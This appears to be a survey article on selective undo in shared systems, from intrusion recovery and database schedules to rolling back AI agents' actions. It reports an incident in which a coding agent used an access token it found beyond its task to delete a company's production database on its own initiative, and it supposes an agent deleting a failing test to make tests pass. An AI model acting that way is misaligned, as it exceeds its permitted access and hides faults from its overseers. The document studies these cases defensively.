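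People's actions are harder to handle, because replay repeats them unchanged while it recalculates what programs did. In the lamp shop, it would repeat all forty orders at €100, even those that customers would not have placed at that price. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a bank page that showed a balance of $1,000 when the correct figure was $2,000. Warp would repeat the customer's clicks on the corrected page without reporting a conflict, even if the customer had acted on the wrong figure. The programmer can add a check for such cases, but has to think of them in advance. Brown and Patterson's rule is more cautious. Any change in a message the user saw can cancel a later deletion, which causes some false alarms.

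Programs don't always repeat themselves either. A remote login creates new encryption keys each time, so the recorded network traffic is useless in a rerun. Warp records the results of functions that return the time, a random number or a new session identifier, and reuses them when the same line of code asks again. If it can't match them up, the repaired site is still free of the attack, but Warp may have to rerun many more page visits and unrelated details may change. (AI agents, which may choose a different step each time, are harder still to rerun.)

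The log also limits how far back an undo can go. Kim and colleagues estimate that a 2 TB disk holds at least a year of RETRO's log for the submission site but only two weeks for the most demanding workload. An attacker who knew this could wait until the system deleted the evidence. Keeping more of the log adds risk, because Warp's log contains everything users typed into the site, including passwords. Warp's prototype also assumes that nobody has changed the website's code since the attack except to apply the security fix. Chandra and colleagues say this assumption is unrealistic but easy to remove by recording each version of the code. Brown and Patterson avoided the problem by logging requests as standard e-mail commands, which a new version of the server can still process.

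All four systems were research prototypes, and neither git revert nor the checkpoints in coding agents rerun anybody's later work. The thesis *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* extended Warp's approach to attacks that spread from one application to another. *Sanare Pluggable Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications* makes recovery easier to add to an existing site. Warp needs changes to the web server and an extension in each browser, while Sanare leaves the application and the server unchanged and uses deep learning to infer which database statements belong to which web request. Warp records these matches, but Sanare's inferences can be wrong. A missed match would leave some of the attacker's data in place, and a false one could remove a legitimate user's work.

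## Keeping a change undoable while others work

A change gets harder to undo as other people build on it, whatever the undo method. A system's designer can limit how much they build on it by blocking their access to the data, or hiding the change from them, until its author has had time to notice a mistake. Others then have to wait, or they work in parallel on versions that may conflict.

### Locks that last as long as the undo

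*MACE* (Newman-Wolfe and Pelimuhandiram, 1991) presented a group editor that ties undo to locks. According to *Issues in the Design of a Toolkit for Supporting Multiple Group Editors* (Knister and Prakash, 1993), MACE users must lock a region before they edit it, and can undo an edit only if they haven't released the lock since. Nobody else can change the region while it is locked, so no colleague's edit can interfere with the undo.

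If Ann locks the paragraph with the deadline for an hour, she can restore 1 May during that time without touching anybody else's text. But a colleague who spots a misspelt word in the paragraph may have to wait an hour to correct it. The lock also doesn't stop Bob from reading "15 May" and writing his line to the printer in another paragraph. To prevent that, the editor would have to hide the paragraph as well.

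DistEdit automatically locks the text a user is editing, usually for a few seconds, so that two people don't type in the same place. Users can also lock a region themselves for minutes or hours. Undo still works after a lock is released, because DistEdit moves the operation being undone past later ones.

Long locks waste a lot of time when many AI agents share the data. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. The agents claimed their tasks in a shared file, and each had to lock the file first. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it. These locks only divided up the work, and locks that kept changes undoable would have to last longer. A time-out like DistEdit's would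 free a forgotten lock, but under MACE's rule the change could then no longer be undone.

Cursor then let agents read freely and made a write fail if the data had changed since the agent last read it. This stops an agent from overwriting a change it hasn't seen, but the agent can still build on a change that is wrong.

Dix recommends locks in live editors only for edits that the program can't translate past each other. The designer has to work out those cases in advance, because a lock is no use once the user has made the edit.

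### What databases hide until commit

Databases apply the same idea to very short periods. *The Problem*, the opening chapter of a database textbook, explains three rules for transactions that run at the same time. A transaction either commits, after which the database guarantees its effects, or aborts, and the database removes them.

In a recoverable schedule, a transaction may commit only after every transaction whose data it has read.

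1. Ann's transaction sets the price to €80.
2. Bob's transaction reads €80, writes an invoice for €80 and asks to commit.
3. The database makes Bob's transaction wait until Ann's has committed.

Bob's transaction can't commit until Ann's has, so the database can still abort his if hers aborts. If his had already committed, the database would have to either keep a wrong invoice or break its guarantee that committed changes last. This rule delays only the commit, but one abort can force many others. In an example from UNSW's lecture slides *Schedule Properties*, the third of three transactions writes X, the second reads X and writes Y, and the first reads Y. If the third aborts, the other two must abort too, although the first and third share no data.

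A cascade-free schedule prevents this by letting transactions read only committed data.

1. Ann's transaction sets the price to €80.
2. Bob's transaction asks for the price, and the database makes it wait.
3. Ann's transaction aborts, and Bob's reads €100.

Bob's transaction now has to wait before doing its work, whereas under the first rule it could do everything except commit.

A strict schedule also forbids overwriting uncommitted data.

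1. Ann's transaction sets the price to €80.
2. Bob's transaction wants to set it to €90 without reading it first, and the database makes it wait.
3. Ann's transaction aborts, the price returns to €100, and Bob's transaction sets it to €90.

Many databases undo a write by restoring the value from just before it. Without the strict rule, Bob's €90 would already be in the field when Ann's transaction aborted, and restoring €100 would erase it. *The Problem* treats €90, the value the field would hold if Ann's transaction had never run, as the right result. Under a strict schedule, no other transaction can read or write the field until Ann's commits or aborts, so restoring the earlier value leaves the field as if hers had never run.

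The wait can be long when many transactions need the same record, such as the stock count of a popular product. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can*, built a system called Bamboo that lets others read a record as soon as a transaction has finished writing to it, before that transaction commits. Bamboo ran up to 4 times as fast as the best conventional method on a standard benchmark, and up to 19 times as fast in an artificial test with a single busy record. The drawback is that one abort could again force others. So hiding unfinished work slows a system most on the busiest records, where a mistake also spreads fastest.

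None of the three rules would have helped the lamp shop, because they protect others only until a transaction commits. If Ann had kept hers open from nine until noon to be safe, nobody could have ordered the lamp in that time.

The rules also don't cover people who read one transaction's output on the screen and act on it in another. *The Problem* suggests holding back all output until the transaction commits, but that doesn't work if it has to show the user something before asking for input.

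### Branches that others see only after review

A branch can keep a change separate from the main branch for days. As long as Ann's change exists only on her branch, nobody else's work on the main branch can depend on it, and she can discard it without affecting that work. Once she merges it, she needs git revert to undo it.

Nobody has to wait while the branch exists, but the others keep working on the old version, and the differences surface when someone merges. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 projects and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same project. They tried to merge one such pair from each of 747 projects and could test 716 of them. Merge conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of the pairs from different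 ones. Many conflicts involved more than a few lines. In 26.8%, one pull request had deleted a file that the other had changed, and in 15.1% both had added the same file with different contents. These figures don't include semantic conflicts, so the real conflict rate is higher.

Smaller changes conflict less often. In *AgenticFlict*, 9.9% of pull requests that changed about 2 lines conflicted with the main branch, compared with nearly 30% of those that changed about 25 lines. The dataset contains only unmerged pull requests, so these rates may be too high for pull requests in general.

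*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes a way for operating systems to avoid merge conflicts. The original files are read-only while branches exist. The system keeps the first branch to commit and discards the others. This suits several agents trying to solve the same problem, because they need only one solution. If Ann and Bob were doing different jobs, one of them would lose a day's work.

Databases can have branches too. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a separate state that can change independently but shares as much unchanged data with the original as possible. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

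Current systems handle this load poorly. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the BranchBench tests on five databases, none of which finished. In the systems built for branching, reading data became 5 to 4,000 times slower, depending on the number of branches and how many were in use at once. Systems built for fast queries took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create a branch. A person who makes one branch a week wouldn't notice these delays. BranchBench assumes that nobody else is using the database, so it doesn't measure the work of merging with other people's changes.

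A branch protects only what it copies. In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent works in a Python session connected to a database. If the system branches only the session, the agent's experiments still change the shared database. If it branches only the database, the session keeps outdated information about it. Outside services are even harder to isolate, because an e-mail sent from a branch still reaches a real person.

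### Delayed release

Gmail's "undo send" delays a message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it, and Gmail can't recall the message afterward, as the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains. The delay is 5 seconds by default, and users can extend it to 10, 20 or 30, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. During the delay nobody can act on the message because nobody has received it. The drawback is that even messages with nothing wrong with them arrive slightly late.

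Even a short delay is useful where copies spread quickly. npm runs the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. Its *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* warns that several thousand mirrors copy each public package within two to three seconds, so anyone who publishes a password by accident has to change it. Delaying publication by 30 seconds would give the publisher a chance to cancel before any mirror had the package.

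Longer delays catch more mistakes but hold up more good changes. Brown and Patterson's four-hour hold on bounce notices was tolerable because senders got an early warning. For the lamp shop, suppose one price change in fifty is a mistake and an hour's delay would catch half of these. The shop would then delay a hundred price changes for each mistake it caught.

A delay works only if somebody can notice the mistake while the change is still hidden. Ann might see the 80 when she checks a preview. If nobody notices until a customer asks why the lamp is so cheap, the delay only postpones the forty orders. A branch has the same limitation, because the people a mistake would harm are the most likely to report it, and they can't see it while it's on the branch.

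### Smaller objects

The measures so far buy safety by making people wait or work apart. Splitting the data into small independent objects avoids both, because more operations then commute. In Dix's drawing program, which gives every shape a number, only four pairs of operations still clash:

- creating a shape and setting one of its attributes
- creating a shape and deleting it
- setting the same attribute of a shape to two different values
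- setting an attribute of a shape and deleting the shape

The list relies on the program never giving a deleted shape's number to a new shape. Reusing a number would cause the same trouble as the reused employee number. Similarly, nobody can reuse an npm package's combination of name and version number, even after its author has withdrawn it.

Locks also get in the way less when objects are small. In *An Efficient Synchronous Collaborative Editing System Employing Dynamic Locking of Varying Granularity* (2007), Preston and Prasad proposed locking larger or smaller parts of a document as needed, so that others can work on the rest.

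The drawback is that the program gives fewer warnings. Suppose the shop stores the lamp's price and the member discount in separate fields. Members get 20% off, so they normally pay €80. After Ann's mistake they pay €64, which is less than the €70 the shop pays its supplier. Bob notices this and sets the discount to zero. Ann then restores the price. The two changes are in different fields and commute, so her undo succeeds, and members now pay €100. If the price and the discount had been one object, the program would have reported a conflict.

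### Estimating whether a change will stay undoable

Before approving a change, a person or a program can check how many people and programs read the object and how often, how soon somebody would notice an error, and whether a way to reverse the change is ready. npm uses some of this information to decide whether authors may withdraw a package. ADTmag's *npm policy changes* (2016) reports that npm apologized after an incident that March, acknowledged that removing one package could break thousands of projects, and limited withdrawal to packages less than 24 hours old.

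The current rule gives authors 72 hours to withdraw a package, provided that no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. npm (2020) added the second part so that authors no longer had to ask its support staff. npm checks these conditions when an author wants to withdraw a package, but an author could look up the dependents and downloads before publishing an update. Private projects don't count as dependents, though their downloads may be included in the total.

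A simple model shows how much the answers matter. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that actions that depend on the change arrive independently at a constant average rate r, and that somebody notices the error after time t. If t is divided into n short intervals, the chance that nothing arrives in one of them is about 1 − rt/n. The chance that nothing arrives in any of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches

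exp(−rt)

as the intervals get shorter. This is the chance that nothing depends on the change yet.

| Dependent actions | Noticed after 1 minute | Noticed after 2 hours | Noticed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per hour | 99.8% | 82% | 9% |
| 1 per hour | 98% | 14% | Practically 0 |
| 13.3 per hour (forty lamp orders in three hours) | 80% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

At the lowest rate, someone has to notice the error within about 31 minutes for a 95% chance that nothing depends on the change yet. In the lamp shop, they have to notice it within 14 seconds.

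If the system hides the change for a time d, the exponent in the model becomes −r(t − d). At 0.1 dependent actions per hour and with a two-hour delay, an error noticed within two hours does no harm. For an error noticed after 24 hours, the delay raises the chance that nothing depends on it yet only from 9% to 11%. Preparing the inverse in advance also helps, because dependent actions keep arriving until the undo is done. If Ann needs ten minutes to find out how to correct the price, the shop gets about two more orders at the wrong price.

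Real changes break some of the model's assumptions. Noticing times vary, and using their average hides the errors that someone catches early. If the times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 24 hours, then at 0.1 dependent actions per hour, the chance that none has happened before someone notices the error is 1/(1 + 2.4), or 29%, instead of 9%. Dependent actions also come in bursts, as when thousands of npm mirrors copy a package within three seconds, and they may stop overnight.

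A bigger problem is that r and t aren't independent, because the people who use a change are often the ones who notice that it is wrong. If one lamp order in forty leads somebody to notice that the price is wrong, the shop will get about forty wrong orders on average, however quickly they arrive.

Rates also differ greatly from one object to another. Xu and colleagues measured whether pull requests overlapped, not whether one depended on another, but their figures allow a rough check. They found that 20.6% of agent pull requests had no other open at the same time, and that the share fell to 6.7% when each pull request's period was extended by a day at both ends. With a seven-day extension, 1,680 pull requests still had no overlap, and 1,233 of those were the only agent pull request in their project. If pull requests arrived at one constant rate everywhere, each added day would reduce the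 share by the same factor, leaving only about 3 without overlap at seven days.

A single average rate therefore predicts r poorly, and it is better to estimate r separately for each object. The project's activity also helps predict r. About 53% of agent pull requests overlapped with another in projects with fewer than six of them, compared with about 90% in the busiest projects.

A team could better estimate the rate r from its own logs by measuring the usual time between a change to an object and someone reading it and then writing something elsewhere. This would overestimate r for objects that everybody reads, like the password file in Taser's tests, and it would miss uses that the logs don't record, such as somebody quoting a price over the phone.

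## Undoing one AI agent's actions in a shared system

Other agents may act on an AI agent's mistake within seconds because they read what it writes to the shared system, while a person who sets a wrong price may have hours before anybody acts on it. In the run where one agent copied a faulty setting before another repaired it, Lyu and colleagues found that the agent made the copy 1.6 seconds after reading the setting. If other agents use a value every thirty seconds on average, the formula exp(−rt) gives a 14% chance that nothing depends on a mistake after one minute, and practically no chance after five.

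One task can also affect several systems, and no single history records all of its effects. An agent may edit a repository, restart a server, update a customer record and post a message, and each of these actions has its own undo or none. A coding agent's checkpoints, for example, cover little beyond the files it edited with its own tools.

Restoring the data doesn't correct agents that have already read the changed value. An agent keeps using the value in its context, the text the model works from, until it reads the data again or gets a message about the change. If an agent has read Ann's deadline of 15 May and Ann then restores 1 May, the document is right but the agent goes on planning for 15 May.

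Finding out why an agent did something is also hard. A log of tool calls can miss most of what the agent had read beforehand. Lyu and colleagues cite S-Bus, which reconstructs agents' reads from their network traffic and could not detect 74% of the reads on a set of coding tasks. Without the reads, nobody can tell which of an agent's operations relied on somebody else's change.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

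PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database while working on a task in the test environment. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

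The best account of the incident comes from the hosting company, Railway, although it has an interest in how the story sounds. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole Railway account, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume through Railway's API. Users have 48 hours to cancel a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the API call had no delay. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable.

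PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's explanation, which Mallett quotes: "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". The explanation fits the events, but the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, so it is weaker evidence than a record made before the call would have been.

At first PocketOS had only a full backup that was three months old. Crane spent hours helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway then recovered the data, which Mallett dates to two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes it as restored "apparently in full".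 The known harm is therefore a 30-hour outage and the manual work, and no old data seems to have been permanently lost.

Railway's account doesn't mention the bookings that people rebuilt by hand, which are the difficult part for selective undo. Suppose a customer booked a car a week before the deletion and the rental company re-entered the booking during the outage. Restoring the old data then creates two records of one rental. A booking first made during the outage exists only in the temporary records. Replacing those records with the recovered data would lose the new booking, and keeping everything would reserve two cars for the first customer. The right result is the recovered data plus the new bookings, without the duplicates. Payment references would identify many duplicates, but some bookings that look like duplicates are separate because the customer booked two cars.

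Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay protects the deleted data but doesn't help merge it with whatever people enter in the meantime. It also covers only deletions that go through Railway. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables with a database command asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that these are "two very different scenarios", because Railway keeps a snapshot for deleted volumes. The chance of recovering from similar losses therefore depends on which tool the agent or person used.

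### Saving the old values first

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to save the old values needed to undo changes that agents make to their own setup, such as their prompts, settings and tools. The system requires two small programs with every modification, one that records the earlier values before the change and one that uses the record to restore them. If the agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the record contains the old value of 30 and the fact that the setting existed. If the setting is new, the restoring program deletes it.

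Models often get these programs wrong. Sah and colleagues gave a model 600 tasks, and its first attempts produced 478 modifications that improved the setup. In 197 cases (41%), the undo did not reliably restore the earlier state. Most of the failures involved things the simple language for these programs couldn't describe, such as an ordered list of processing steps. With a richer language and up to four more attempts, the model repaired 180 of the 197.

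They then tested selective undo on 300 other tasks. In each, the agent modified its setup, a legitimate change followed, and the undo had to remove the modification while keeping the later change. The table gives the number of successes out of 300.

| Method | Later change in another part of the setup | Later change in the same structure |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the whole setup | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot of only the values the modification touched | 300 | 159 |
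| Programs generated with EvoUndo | 243 | 131 |

The whole snapshot fails because of how the tests are designed, as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. The narrow snapshot did better than the generated programs in both tests, and there was no task on which only the generated program succeeded. An agent that can save the exact old values therefore has little reason to write a restoring program. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where saving the old values is impossible or not enough, but they haven't shown that it does better in those cases.

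The right-hand column is closer to what happens in shared work. There, the later change altered an item next to the modified one, never the same item, for example by adding another step to a list that the modification had already extended. Success still fell to about half, probably because restoring a whole list also removes anything added to it since, just as restoring a file does.

EvoUndo's check wouldn't catch this problem because it runs each restoring program directly after the modification, in many different starting states, but never after a later change. In Prakash and Knister's terms, it tests whether an operation followed by its inverse cancels out, not whether the inverse still works after other operations intervene. The experiment is also easier than real shared work, because both changes affect one agent's small setup and nobody has acted on the result.

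### Tools with a built-in undo

CoAgent, the system by Lyu and colleagues, saves old values in the systems that agents share. Each tool that changes something has three parts:

- Prepare runs just before the change and saves what an undo will need. Before a command that deletes a database, it copies the tables and their rows.
- Exec makes the change.
- Reverse restores the state from before the change. CoAgent can run it at any time until the agent's session commits, and then deletes the saved data.

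A separate agent with read-only access to the shared system writes these tools on request. It built 25 tools over 71 server-maintenance tasks. Twelve of the tools made changes, and all twelve had a working way to undo them.

A prepare step would have saved PocketOS's data if the agent had used a tool that had one, but the agent called Railway directly with a token it had found. CoAgent assumes that agents can access the shared system only through its tools, so an operator would have to keep such tokens away from agents.

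Reversing one agent's action on its own would erase any changes others have since made to the same object. CoAgent therefore puts the agents in a fixed order when they start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another in that order. Suppose a stock count is 10, agent 1 comes first in the order and has to double it, and agent 2 has to add 5. Agent 2 writes before agent 1, which makes the count 15. When agent 1 then tries to double it, CoAgent reverses the addition, doubles 10 to 20 and adds 5 again. The count ends at 25, whereas doubling 15 would have given 30.

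Some actions, such as e-mailing a customer or making a payment, can't be undone. CoAgent refuses to run the tools that perform them until every agent earlier in the order has committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it may go ahead. A strict schedule makes other agents wait until a change is final, whereas this rule delays the irreversible action until nothing earlier in the order can change. This prevents a payment based on a figure that an earlier agent is about to correct, but not one that is wrong for another reason. An agent late in the order may also wait a long time if the earlier ones run for hours.

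Lyu and colleagues designed ten pairs of tasks to interfere with each other and tested the system ten times on each pair. The last column of the table shows one of these pairs, the case of the faulty setting.

| Coordination between the two agents | Average speed compared with working in turn | Time and result with the faulty setting |
|---|---|---|
| Working in turn | 1 | 50.2 seconds, correct |
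| None | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds, wrong |
| Locks until commit | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds, correct |
| Abort and start again after a conflict | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds, correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds, correct |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's success rate was about 5% below that of agents working in turn, and it used 15% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. These results are good, but they come from tests with two agents at a time. With twenty agents, each late write could force CoAgent to reverse and repeat many other writes.

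### Refusing an undo that strands a valid record

CoAgent can't help with a mistake noticed the next day, because the saved data is gone by then. Often the only option left is compensation, and an agent can easily propose a compensating action that covers only part of the damage. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that treats everything an agent wants to write, including an undo, as a proposal. A program that doesn't use a language model checks each proposal against declared rules and the currently valid records. Only accepted proposals enter the log of committed changes.

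One of the rules rejects any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on a cancelled one. Suppose an agent cancels a lamp reservation but leaves the invoice and the delivery in place. The lamp goes back on sale, somebody else buys it, and the courier arrives to find it gone. The invoice and the delivery each still look correct, so other agents will keep acting on them. Under the rule, the agent has to deal with both before it can cancel the reservation. As in Joyce, a single dependent record that nobody can cancel may block the whole undo.

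Chang and Geng tested the rule in seven scenarios with cancelled and replaced records. The comparison systems made seven errors in what they counted as currently valid, and Mnemosyne made none. Chang and Geng also ran four workflows in Temporal, a system that runs long processes and retries failed steps. With conventional checks, Temporal accepted all four, although only one was valid. Of the others, one relied on outdated information, one made a repair that destroyed the evidence of the fault, and one made a compensation that stranded a dependent record. With Mnemosyne's check added, the three invalid workflows failed and the valid one went through. The check reduced the number of operations per second by 5 to 7%.

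These tests mainly show that the rules work as written, since Chang and Geng built the cases around them. As they acknowledge, a developer could write the same checks for Temporal. A small trial with live models is more informative about agents. Four models each proposed ten responses to mid-plan disruptions. Mnemosyne rejected 16 of the 40, and none of the proposals it accepted broke a rule. Four of the rejections counted as explicit safety rejections, including one for a repair that touched two operations when the limit was one.

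The guarantee covers only declared dependencies. Bob bought forty more lamps because of the lamp orders, but Mnemosyne would let an agent cancel those orders without flagging his purchase unless its records linked the two.

### Finding dependencies that no log shows

A language model can read the content that such records leave out. It could detect from the project plan that 8 May is exactly a week before 15 May and suggest that Bob's line to the printer relies on Ann's deadline. But this is a guess from the text, and the two dates could be a week apart by chance.

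CoAgent provides some evidence of how well models judge what to redo. When an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has read, CoAgent sends the later agent a message. The later agent then works out whether its plan relied on the old value and which steps to redo. In the faulty-setting case, the new object was a trial copy of a service, and only one of its settings came from the outdated value. The agent corrected that setting with one command, 6.4 seconds after the original had changed. In five of the 100 trials, agents running an inexpensive model misjudged a message.

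Finding everything that depends on an undone change is harder. In CoAgent, each agent judged only its own steps, and its context still contained what it had read. If Ann undoes a change a week later, the dependent work may have been done by people or by agents whose sessions have ended. Lyu and colleagues are themselves sceptical of models that judge other agents' work, because a model reviewing merged code has to reconstruct each agent's intentions from the code alone and, they argue, usually can't.

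Small error rates also compound. Suppose a model judges each possible dependency correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then has a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) of judging fourteen correctly, and a 13% chance of judging all forty lamp orders correctly. Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that misunderstands one order is likely to misunderstand similar ones.

If the model wrongly adds a suspected dependency to a list, somebody loses a minute checking it, but if it wrongly dismisses one, it may leave damage that nobody looks for. Dismissing suspected dependencies also saves the most work, however, as with the password file in Taser's tests. A reasonable compromise is to let the model dismiss a dependency when a test would reveal the mistake, for example because the code would stop compiling, and to have someone confirm the dismissal otherwise.

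A long-running agent's own memory can also depend on a change that is later undone. An agent might store the note "files due a week before 15 May" and use it a month after Ann has restored the old date. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, found that when a stored fact is corrected, systems rarely re-examine the summaries and skills they derived from it.

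### Rerunning and repairing other agents' work

Once somebody has removed a change, the agents that used it can start again or repair what they did. Starting again throws away minutes or hours of the model's work. In CoAgent's tests, aborting and restarting after every conflict used 83% more tokens than having the agents work one at a time. In the faulty-setting case, restarting discarded about 32 seconds of work, most of which was correct.

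Selective re-execution is less useful for agents than for ordinary programs. RETRO could stop early when a rerun program gave the same result. An agent that runs again may word its text differently or take other steps, and an exact comparison would treat any difference as a change that affects everyone downstream. The rerun could also replace a good solution, which others have already built on, with a different good one.

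Repairing a schedule keeps more of the existing work than recomputing it. Chang and Geng compared the two approaches on six workshop schedules in which a machine breaks down. Repairing only the affected part changed 7 operations on average. Recomputing the rest of the schedule changed 60 and affected every job, but the new schedules were usually shorter. In an organization, people may have prepared for the operations that move, so a longer schedule with few changes can be better. Repair scores better on Chang and Geng's measure, which includes this disruption, but they chose the weights themselves.

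Several agents making repairs at once can keep undoing each other's repairs. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, agent 1 has to set x to half of y, and agent 2 has to set y to half of x. If both values start at 16, both agents read 16 and write 8. Each then learns that the other's value has changed and corrects its own to 4, then to 2, and so on. With a fixed order that puts agent 1 first, agent 1's 8 stands and only agent 2 has to correct its value, to 4. An undo can start a similar loop if one agent removes a function and another, finding its own code broken, puts it back. To prevent this, somebody has to decide in advance which agent's change stands.

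A repair can also hide the damage. After Ann's revert, Bob's test still expects an invoice of 1,700 cents, and an agent told to make the tests pass could delete the test. Mnemosyne rejects a repair that removes the evidence of a fault unless its rules can confirm that the fault is gone. In Chang and Geng's test of this rule, two comparison systems each accepted 20 such repairs. Mnemosyne accepted none, and it accepted all eight repairs that fixed the fault.

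### Showing people what an undo can reach

Before asking for an undo, people need to know what it can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. For each task, the user can see the values the agent should set, the facts that must not change, and what the applications currently show. If the task is to postpone a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight that somebody has already paid for should not.

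TaskVM classifies an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Unticking a box in an unsubmitted form is reversible because it leaves no trace. Sending a mistaken message is compensatable because the agent can send a correction. Deleting an account's archive or settling a payment is irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM shows a preview that lists the steps it would restore or repeat and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically.

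These labels describe the type of action and don't account for what has happened since. Moving a calendar entry is easy to reverse until a colleague books a train for the new date. TaskVM also plans the rollback from its own action history, which won't contain the colleague's booking. It does warn the user if somebody else changes a value it is tracking, so a user who knew about the train could add it to the facts that must stay as they are.

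Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary screen-operating agents on 36 tasks, all with the same model. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks, against 18 and 17 for the others, but took about twice as long or more. Six of its trials included a request to restore an earlier state, and it succeeded in four. The other agents failed all eight of their restore trials because they had no restore command. In a separate study, 37 people used TaskVM and a chat interface with the same recorded results. They felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more, but that doesn't help if the preview omits something a colleague has done since, such as booking a train.

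Most research on long-running agents doesn't deal with undo. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 concern retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any kind of rollback, fewer than for any other stage they counted. The 27 include systems that revert a stored fact, cancel a half-finished task or undo an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the figure is too low for stored facts and almost certainly too high for outside effects. It also counts publications, so it is weak evidence about products, some of which have had checkpoints for a while.

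The survey's explanation for the gap agrees with EvoUndo and CoAgent. When an agent acts, it has to record the information needed to undo the action later, and few systems do this. Benchmarks for agents that act in realistic software check whether an action was right, but not whether someone could trace and undo a wrong one, so adding rollback doesn't raise an agent's score.

### Who should authorize an undo that affects others

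The main argument for automatic undo is speed. If other agents use a wrong value every thirty seconds and a person takes ten minutes to approve the undo, about twenty more actions will depend on that value. Agents also work at night, when nobody may be there to approve an undo. People who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that people supervise automation less well when they only watch it.

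Human approval is useful because an undo can do as much harm as the original mistake. PocketOS's agent deleted the database while trying to fix something else. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. Somebody may also have to decide what the undo should achieve, such as what price the lamp customers should pay.

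Much of the disagreement goes away if a system treats stopping a change from spreading and undoing it as separate steps. The system can pause the agents that use a doubtful value, or hold back their irreversible actions, without deleting anyone's work, and a person can lift the pause later. When a TaskVM user pauses a task and changes its goal, TaskVM discards any action the agent had prepared under the old goal. Pausing agents for a false alarm wastes some working time, but that seems acceptable when agents act within seconds.

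The undo can then be automatic if the agent has changed only its own work and nobody has read the result, provided the system records reads. If others have relied on the change, the right to make it shouldn't include the right to undo everything built on it. For example, if Ann's agent created a table and Bob added rows, the agent's right to create tables shouldn't let it delete Bob's rows. As in Joyce, the agent should need permission for everything the undo touches, and its permissions should never exceed Ann's. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account, so an agent using it to undo something could have done as much damage as the deletion did.

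CoAgent ranks agents in an order and can undo the work of one later in that order without asking. It then tells that agent, which decides whether to try again. This works for agents that are still running and can easily repeat a step, but not for Bob, who may have promised the result to somebody.

The owner of each affected piece of human work should decide what happens to it, as in the lamp shop. An agent can speed this up by preparing a list for each owner, grouping similar entries such as the forty orders into one decision, and marking entries it only suspects were affected. It can then carry out the owners' decisions. The same division would suit PocketOS. Its software could match rebuilt bookings to recovered ones by payment reference, and each rental company could decide about the rest by phoning the customer to ask whether there should be one car or two.
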